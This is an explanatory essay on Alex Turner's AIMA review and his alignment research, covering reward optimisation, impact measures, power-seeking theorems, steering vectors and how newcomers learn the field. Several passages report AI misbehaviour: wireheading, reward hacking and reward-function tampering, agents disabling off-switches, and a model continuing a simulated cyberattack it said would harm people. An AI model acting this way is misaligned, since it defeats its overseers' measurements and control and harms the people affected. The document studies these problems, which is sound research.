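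Turner compares this to researchers trying to predict the shape of water. They begin with easy cases, such as water in a vase, and leave the ocean for later. For rain, they choose a bell-curve formula that depends on whether a drop has hit the ground. They film millions of drops, train a neural network to spot the moment of impact, and fit the formula to the results. Then a drop hits a sharp corner and splashes in a new way, so they add another special case and collect more data. Turner concludes that they could instead "derive fluid dynamics".

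Turner's comparison was a good guide to what would fail. Large language models now handle English far better than hand-written grammars did. Developers trained general-purpose networks to predict enormous amounts of text, and the networks learned grammar in the process. Nobody had to derive an equivalent of fluid dynamics for language. This resembles how the researchers in Turner's story film millions of raindrops, except that the developers did not choose a formula in advance.

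"The Bitter Lesson", an essay that the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton published a year after Turner's review, explains this outcome better. Sutton argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, made short-term gains, and then lost to general methods, particularly search and learning, that used growing computing power. Turner and Sutton agree about hand-built knowledge, but Sutton's alternative is to scale up general methods, which does not require anyone to understand the subject as physicists understand water.

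Quick fixes have also done better than Turner's argument suggests. Sutton's chess example is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search. Deep Blue used both quiescence search and singular extensions.

More recent evidence suggests that algorithms matter more than a simple reading of Sutton implies. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses the record at Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. Kaplan uses Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet to illustrate how much reinforcement learning can add after the first stage of training. The three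 models were almost equally good at predicting text after that stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The software improvements behind this include many that Turner might have called tricks. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public model recipe and public text collection from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. Much of the improvement in data came from collecting and filtering text, which is useful but doesn't provide a theory of language.

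If those two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year, well below Epoch AI's estimate. Scale may explain part of the gap. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and more in large ones, and Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations. The benefit of a new method may therefore not show up until someone can afford to try it on a large model.

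Turner's advice to avoid hand-written rules has held up well. His preference for fundamentals over engineering has less support, because much of the progress came from engineering that did scale. In 2024, Turner wrote that he had once expected general AI to take longer and to come through robotics and deep reinforcement learning, and that systems that learn language had turned out "much friendlier and softer".

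### Wireheading and "Why would it care?"

Turner's remarks on alignment are brief. In chapter 2, Russell and Norvig advise judging an agent by the state of its environment, because an agent judged by its own opinion of its performance could score perfectly by deluding itself. Turner replied that this only works if there is a boundary between whatever grades and whatever acts, and he said there isn't one.

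For example, the designers of a robot vacuum cleaner want a clean floor, but they have to measure cleanliness with a sensor and calculate a score on a computer. Both are physical objects in the robot's environment, so a sufficiently capable robot could cover the sensor or change the stored score instead of cleaning. Alignment researchers call this wireheading. Defining success as a clean floor does not prevent it, because the robot still receives only the measurement.

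In chapter 26, Russell and Norvig mention the hope that a robot clever enough to wipe out humanity would also be clever enough to see that its designers had not intended this. Turner's whole response was "Why would it care?" In the expected utility formula, greater intelligence makes the agent's probabilities more accurate, including those about what its designers meant, but it does not change the utilities. An agent could understand its designers perfectly and still choose whatever scores highest on the objective they gave it.

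Language models can show a similar gap between what they say and what they do. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that an Anthropic model often continued a simulated cyberattack in situations where, when asked separately, it answered that continuing would harm real people. In many runs, however, the model attacked without considering harm at all.

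The worry about wireheading assumes that an agent wants a high score. Turner questioned that assumption in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward over doing the task when it can't have both. For example, if it could either eat pizza or get reward, it would take the reward. Turner argued that the definition of reinforcement learning does not guarantee such agents, and that people should not expect it to produce them by default.

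The argument is easiest to follow in REINFORCE, a simple training algorithm. After the network takes action *a* in state *s*, the algorithm changes the network's weights by

α × R × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π is the probability that the network gives to the action, and ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. R is the reward and α is a small constant. The reward sets the size of the change, but the network doesn't have to receive it as an input. If a robot earns rewards for cleaning and never covers its sensor, training strengthens whatever led it to clean. The formula doesn't give it a desire for R. But if the robot does cover the sensor during training and gets a high reward, the same formula makes it more likely to do so again.

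In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which, like REINFORCE, adjust the network directly and don't use a model of the environment to plan. The LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The case is clearest for systems that plan, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero. It is rewarded for winning and searches for moves that lead to a win, so it is natural to say that the search aims at reward. Another critic called Turner's essay harmful, saying that it covered a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents and that language models cheat on tasks precisely because they optimise reward.

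Turner answered that "reward hacking" covers two different things. A model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test has found an unintended way of doing well at the task, while a model that alters the program calculating its reward is pursuing the reward itself. Turner thought that almost all the reward hacking seen in language models was of the first kind. As evidence, he cited an Anthropic experiment that gradually led Claude towards tampering with its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

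That experiment is from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the much more capable agents of late 2026. It also tested only tampering. As Turner acknowledges, a model might choose ordinary actions because they bring reward, and researchers have no reliable way to distinguish this motive from others.

Turner has also withdrawn one of the essay's arguments. He had reasoned that a system would develop its main goals early in training, before it knew what reward was. But language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously from standard training. He would accept that he was wrong if a system trained that way chose reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks, and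 tried to influence the reward signal itself.

The 2022 argument weakens Turner's earlier concern about wireheading more than it weakens the question "Why would it care?" If training does not automatically make an agent want its score, it does not automatically make the agent want what its designers intended either. Whether the agent cares depends on which motives training happened to strengthen.

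## Does textbook study prepare someone for alignment research?

After AIMA, Turner planned to make proofs a strength by the time he finished Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right*. He titled his review of that book "The First Rung", which suggests he had come to expect this to take longer. By 2022 he had completed a doctorate, with a thesis in which he counted 281 theorems he had proved. He had also reviewed eleven books after Axler's, so AIMA can only have been a small part of his preparation.

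### What Turner did next

In 2018 Turner decided he would rather face expulsion than miss an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. That decision gave him the courage to find a new adviser who would let him work on AI safety, whatever happened to his funding. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he says he interned at CHAI for several summers and later held a postdoctoral post there. Russell, who co-wrote AIMA, founded CHAI, but that doesn't show that reading the textbook got Turner in.

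Turner's first research topic was impact measures, which he took up in the spring of 2018, around the time of the AIMA review. It is hard to list everything a robot should avoid breaking while it cleans a room, so an impact measure penalises any action that is a "big deal", whatever the task. Earlier proposals measured how much an action changed the state of the world, while Turner's measured how much it changed the agent's own ability to achieve things. For example, a bomb that explodes in an empty desert changes the world physically but hardly affects what anyone can do.

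Turner called the method attainable utility preservation (AUP). The agent gets its ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, minus a penalty:

R(*s*, *a*) − (λ/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The designers can generate the N extra objectives at random. Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could do on objective *i* after taking the action, Qᵢ(*s*, ∅) is how well it could do after waiting, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose there is one extra objective and λ is 0.5. Pushing a crate into a corner saves time worth 2 points, but the crate can never be moved out again, which cuts the score the agent could reach on the extra objective from 10 to 4. The penalty is 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the shortcut isn't worth taking. Gains in ability count as well as losses, so an agent that disables its off-switch to keep its options open is also penalized.

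In 2019 Turner turned to power-seeking. Staying alive helps with almost any goal, and he thought it should be possible to prove something similar about artificial agents. He defined the power an agent has in state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random, V\*(*s*) is the most reward an agent could collect from *s* onwards, and E averages over the possible reward functions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

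In a simple example, a corridor leads to several rooms, and an agent that enters a room stays there forever. Each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The formula then reduces to the average reward of the best room available, which is 1/2 with one room and 3/4 with three. If the agent can either switch off, which acts as a single room, or stay on and choose among three others, switching off is best only if its reward is the highest of the four, which has a probability of 1/4. Staying on therefore gives the highest long-run average reward under three quarters of the reward functions. Turner and his co-authors proved general versions of this result for environments with certain symmetries.

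NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, selected two of Turner's papers for spotlight presentations. The 2020 paper tested AUP in large, chaotic simulated environments. The agent learned to destroy red dots and leave fragile green patterns alone, even though it had no explicit penalty for touching the patterns. The 2021 paper presented the theorems on power-seeking.

Turner's reading plausibly helped most with the theorems. Both formulas are based on Markov decision processes, which model states, actions and rewards. AIMA introduces these, but so does the reinforcement learning textbook that Turner reviewed later in 2018. In 2024, he described the power-seeking work as "effectively wielding the math I had learned". The general proofs required more mathematics than AIMA teaches, so the later books probably helped more.

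How textbooks produced the rest is less clear. AUP depended on a new idea of what impact means, and Turner wrote down the equation at a library whiteboard after talking to a friend. The 2020 experiments needed engineering, and he also had to learn to write academic papers, which he says he used to do badly. He was prepared to risk expulsion for an internship and to spend 24 hours in two days on a textbook, so he might have done well after reading quite different books.

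Turner's next success needed much less mathematics. In early 2023 he was studying a network that steered a mouse through a maze towards some cheese. He subtracted the network's internal activity without the cheese from its activity with the cheese to get a "cheese vector". When he subtracted that vector from the network's activity as it ran, the mouse ignored the cheese. This was the first method he tried. He and the researchers he was mentoring then used similar "steering vectors" to change the tone and topic of a language model's writing. On its *Alex Turner* page, MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, calls the technique a staple. It doesn't always work. At Google DeepMind, Turner and a colleague tried to use it to improve Gemini's benchmark scores and failed.

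Turner left Google DeepMind in 2026, after Google signed a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Turner had worked there on AI safety for more than two years. He objected that the contract had no binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In July 2026 he was unemployed and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

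### The 2022 retrospective

Looking back on his doctorate in 2022, Turner counted trying to catch up with other thinkers among his mistakes. He admired researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who knew about subjects as different as thermodynamics and information theory, and he felt he had to learn as much as they had. He studied analysis, geometry and topology partly for this reason. A list of prerequisites also gave him an obvious next step, without which he would have felt adrift. He thought he could have stopped this habit in 2018, the year he read AIMA, if he had been more honest with himself.

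Turner also regretted staying with comfortable problems. In 2019 another researcher, Daniel Filan, suggested that he put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner felt unready and told himself he should read more papers first. He later called this a rationalisation, because nobody feels ready for that exercise. Proving theorems had clear boundaries and felt good, so he kept working on impact measures and power-seeking long after he should have stopped.

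His opinion of the results had fallen too. In 2022 he called AUP "pointless" for aligning artificial general intelligence, though he still thought it was cool. By 2024 he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 power-seeking paper because it treats reward as the agent's goal.

But Turner listed learning a lot of mathematics among his successes, along with both lines of research. These judgements are compatible because the mathematics let him prove the theorems but didn't help him decide which ones were worth proving. Textbook exercises give little practice at that, because the author has already chosen the questions.

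One commenter thought Turner was being too hard on himself. The commenter said that trying to catch up, worrying about credibility and deferring to experts are normal ways to get through a doctorate, and that people naturally stop needing them as they become independent researchers. The commenter added that a beginner who finds a paper confusing has usually misunderstood it, while an experienced researcher is more likely to have found a mistake. The commenter worried that readers would do the opposite of Turner's "mistakes" from the start and conclude that they needn't learn from people who know more.

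The commenter also defended Turner over a case that Turner had presented as a near miss. Early in 2022, Quintin Pope brought him a new theory of alignment. Turner took a few days to admit to himself that it might be right, because taking it seriously did not seem sceptical enough. He then gave it a 5 per cent chance of leading fairly directly to a solution, and decided that this justified risking some of his reputation to publicise it. The commenter saw this as a success because Turner had spent years earning credibility and then used it well.

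The commenter is right that a newcomer should learn what alignment researchers already know, and that trying to catch up with them is a reasonable way to do it. This argument gives weaker support for learning topology just because Yudkowsky or Christiano might know it. Deference also has limits, even for beginners. Turner once read that dogs are born salivating at the sight of food, and doubted it because a dog would need an inborn way of recognising food. Though he was not an expert in psychology, he needed only about eight minutes of searching to find Pavlov's account of puppies raised on milk, which did not salivate when they first saw bread or meat.

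The reply dealt mostly with these social habits. It is less relevant to Turner's regret about comfortable problems, which is the more serious warning for someone working through a reading list. There is usually more to read, so a reader can make steady progress through textbooks while putting off research for a long time.

### How readers received the AIMA review

On TurnTrout's sequence page in May 2026, the AIMA review had 31 points and 8 comments. The 2021 post on self-teaching had 376 points and 77 comments, and the 2022 retrospective had 334 points and 67 comments. The AIMA review scored about the same as Turner's other book reviews, which mostly have between 22 and 42 points. Only his reviews of Euclid's *Elements* and an economics textbook scored much higher.

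Part of the gap may come from changes in how many people read and voted on LessWrong. But Turner's 2020 reviews of books on differential equations and functional analysis scored 39 and 32, while his post on problem relaxation from the same year scored 120. Readers seem to have preferred general lessons about learning and research to notes on a particular book, which makes sense because the notes are most useful to people reading that book. Points show only that readers liked a post, and someone could vote for the AIMA review without reading AIMA.

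Another LessWrong member read AIMA for the same reason as Turner and posted a much shorter review. This reader knew a little about machine learning but not much about search, knowledge representation or Bayesian networks, and found the book a useful overview. Like Turner, the reader highlighted problem relaxation, with the example of a plan for moving packages by air that ignores the planes' fuel limits.

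The second reader also took a list of reasons why a learning system can fail:

- The right answer may lie outside the set of rules it can learn.
- The data may contain too much noise for anyone to predict perfectly.
- The sample may not represent the wider world.
- The set of possible rules may be too complicated to search.

Alignment researchers can make practical use of this point from AIMA. Unrepresentative data is close to the problem in Soares's example, where the trainer never shows the system a smiling animatronic figure labelled "bad".

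Boosting puzzled the reader more. This method trains a series of simple classifiers, each giving more weight to the examples that the previous ones got wrong, and then combines their predictions. The reader wondered how this could help when the first mistakes came from noise. That was a good question, because boosting keeps giving more weight to mislabelled examples and can do badly as a result.

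The two reviews are similar in form, but that isn't evidence that one influenced the other. Both reviews describe AIMA as offering a broad knowledge of methods that a newcomer might not otherwise meet. Neither review can show whether that knowledge leads to research.

### Starting with projects

Some recent advice is to read far less before starting research. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, Nanda (2025) recommends learning "the absolute minimal basics as quickly as possible" and the rest by doing research. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it works. Nanda recommends spending at most a month on the basics, and warns that academic people in particular tend to spend months reading papers before writing any code.

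The guide assumes some Python and introductory machine learning. In the first month, learners build a small transformer and learn to program four techniques for examining one. The guide does not list AIMA as essential. Based on Turner's page counts and hours, the book took him roughly 66 hours, or more than a third of a full-time month. The third edition would not have taught him about transformers, which came later.

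One of Nanda's exercises uses a steering vector. The learner gets a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through a small model, and calculates

*v* = average activity on happy prompts − average activity on sad prompts

The learner then adds *v* to the small model's activity while it writes, and has another language model rate how happy the text seems. If the method works, the ratings rise. A newcomer who follows this guide may therefore use a technique that Turner helped popularise, without reading any of the textbooks he studied.

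Once learners know the basics, Nanda suggests they spend two to four weeks on small projects lasting one to five days each. The projects don't have to be original or good enough to publish. He advises learners to try something else if they have learned nothing in two hours, and to spend at least an hour at the end of each project working out what went wrong. Longer projects come later, in sprints of one or two weeks. Nanda thinks beginners can learn to choose good problems later, and start with ideas from a mentor or an existing paper.

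In the comments, a recent graduate asked how long to spend choosing a research area after an introductory course such as BlueDot's had covered the alignment problem. Nanda replied that trying the basics is one of the best ways to choose, and that many people new to the field spend a weekend on a small project for their MATS application. The graduate thanked Nanda for the push towards action, and said they had been following link after link about what to work on and got less done as a result.

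Training courses follow a similar pattern. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four- to five-week bootcamp in machine learning engineering for AI safety. Its optional first week reviews neural network fundamentals. ARENA had run eight courses when it invited applications for a ninth, scheduled for 5 October to 6 November 2026. TARA teaches the ARENA curriculum over 14 Saturdays in the Asia-Pacific region, for people who work or study full-time, and ends with a project.

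Former ARENA participants have gone on to MATS and to engineering jobs at safety organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. At the end of the course in early 2026, ARENA counted 24 participants who were applying or planning to apply for full-time technical safety jobs. These figures don't show that a bootcamp prepares people better than textbooks, because people who join one are probably keen and capable already. But a bootcamp provides teachers, colleagues and a deadline, which Turner had to arrange himself or do without.

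Language models now make it easier to study alone, whichever route someone takes. They could have helped Turner, who had trouble checking his answers to AIMA's exercises. Nanda recommends giving a model the relevant paper or source code, explaining a technique to it, and correcting the explanation until the model finds no errors. The learner can avoid flattery by telling the model that someone else wrote the explanation. Nanda wrote in September 2025 that models were often more knowledgeable than novices but struggled to outperform experts, and he expected this part of the guide to become outdated quickly.

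Coding agents probably strengthen the case for starting projects early, since a newcomer can ask one to write and run an experiment. But they also make it easier to produce a convincing graph without understanding it. That is a good reason to keep Nanda's rule that learners should be able to program the core techniques themselves, even if they later leave most of the coding to an agent.

### Where deeper foundations help

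Nanda's advice suits mechanistic interpretability because experiments there need few resources and give quick results. Theoretical work can be much slower. Turner spent about two years developing the definitions and proofs for the power-seeking paper, and a series of five-day projects would have been a poor way to learn the mathematics.

Mathematical alignment research also continues outside MIRI. The founders of Sequent, a non-profit started in 2026, include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post to apply singular learning theory to alignment. This theory uses algebraic geometry to study models in which many parameter settings work equally well.

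Standard statistical theory can fail even for a tiny model. Suppose a model predicts *y* = *a* × *b* × *x*, and the true value of *y* is always zero. The model is then perfect whenever *a* = 0 or *b* = 0, and these settings form two crossing lines on a graph of *a* against *b*. Standard theory assumes a single best point, with the error rising around it like the sides of a bowl, and this description fails where the lines cross. Neural networks have many parameters that can trade off against each other in similar ways. Someone who wants to work on this needs mathematical training that AIMA doesn't provide.

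A newcomer can choose what to study by starting from a research problem. A former manager of MIRI's communications team moved into full-time technical alignment research in January 2026. The researcher had a strong background in computer science but had not learned several important subjects, and spent the first months mostly studying. The reading came out of work with John Wentworth, who studies "natural abstractions". A few hours of his explanations supplied about a week of material. The researcher also planned to write up the ideas that Wentworth had never properly explained in print, which would be useful to others and might expose gaps in the theory.
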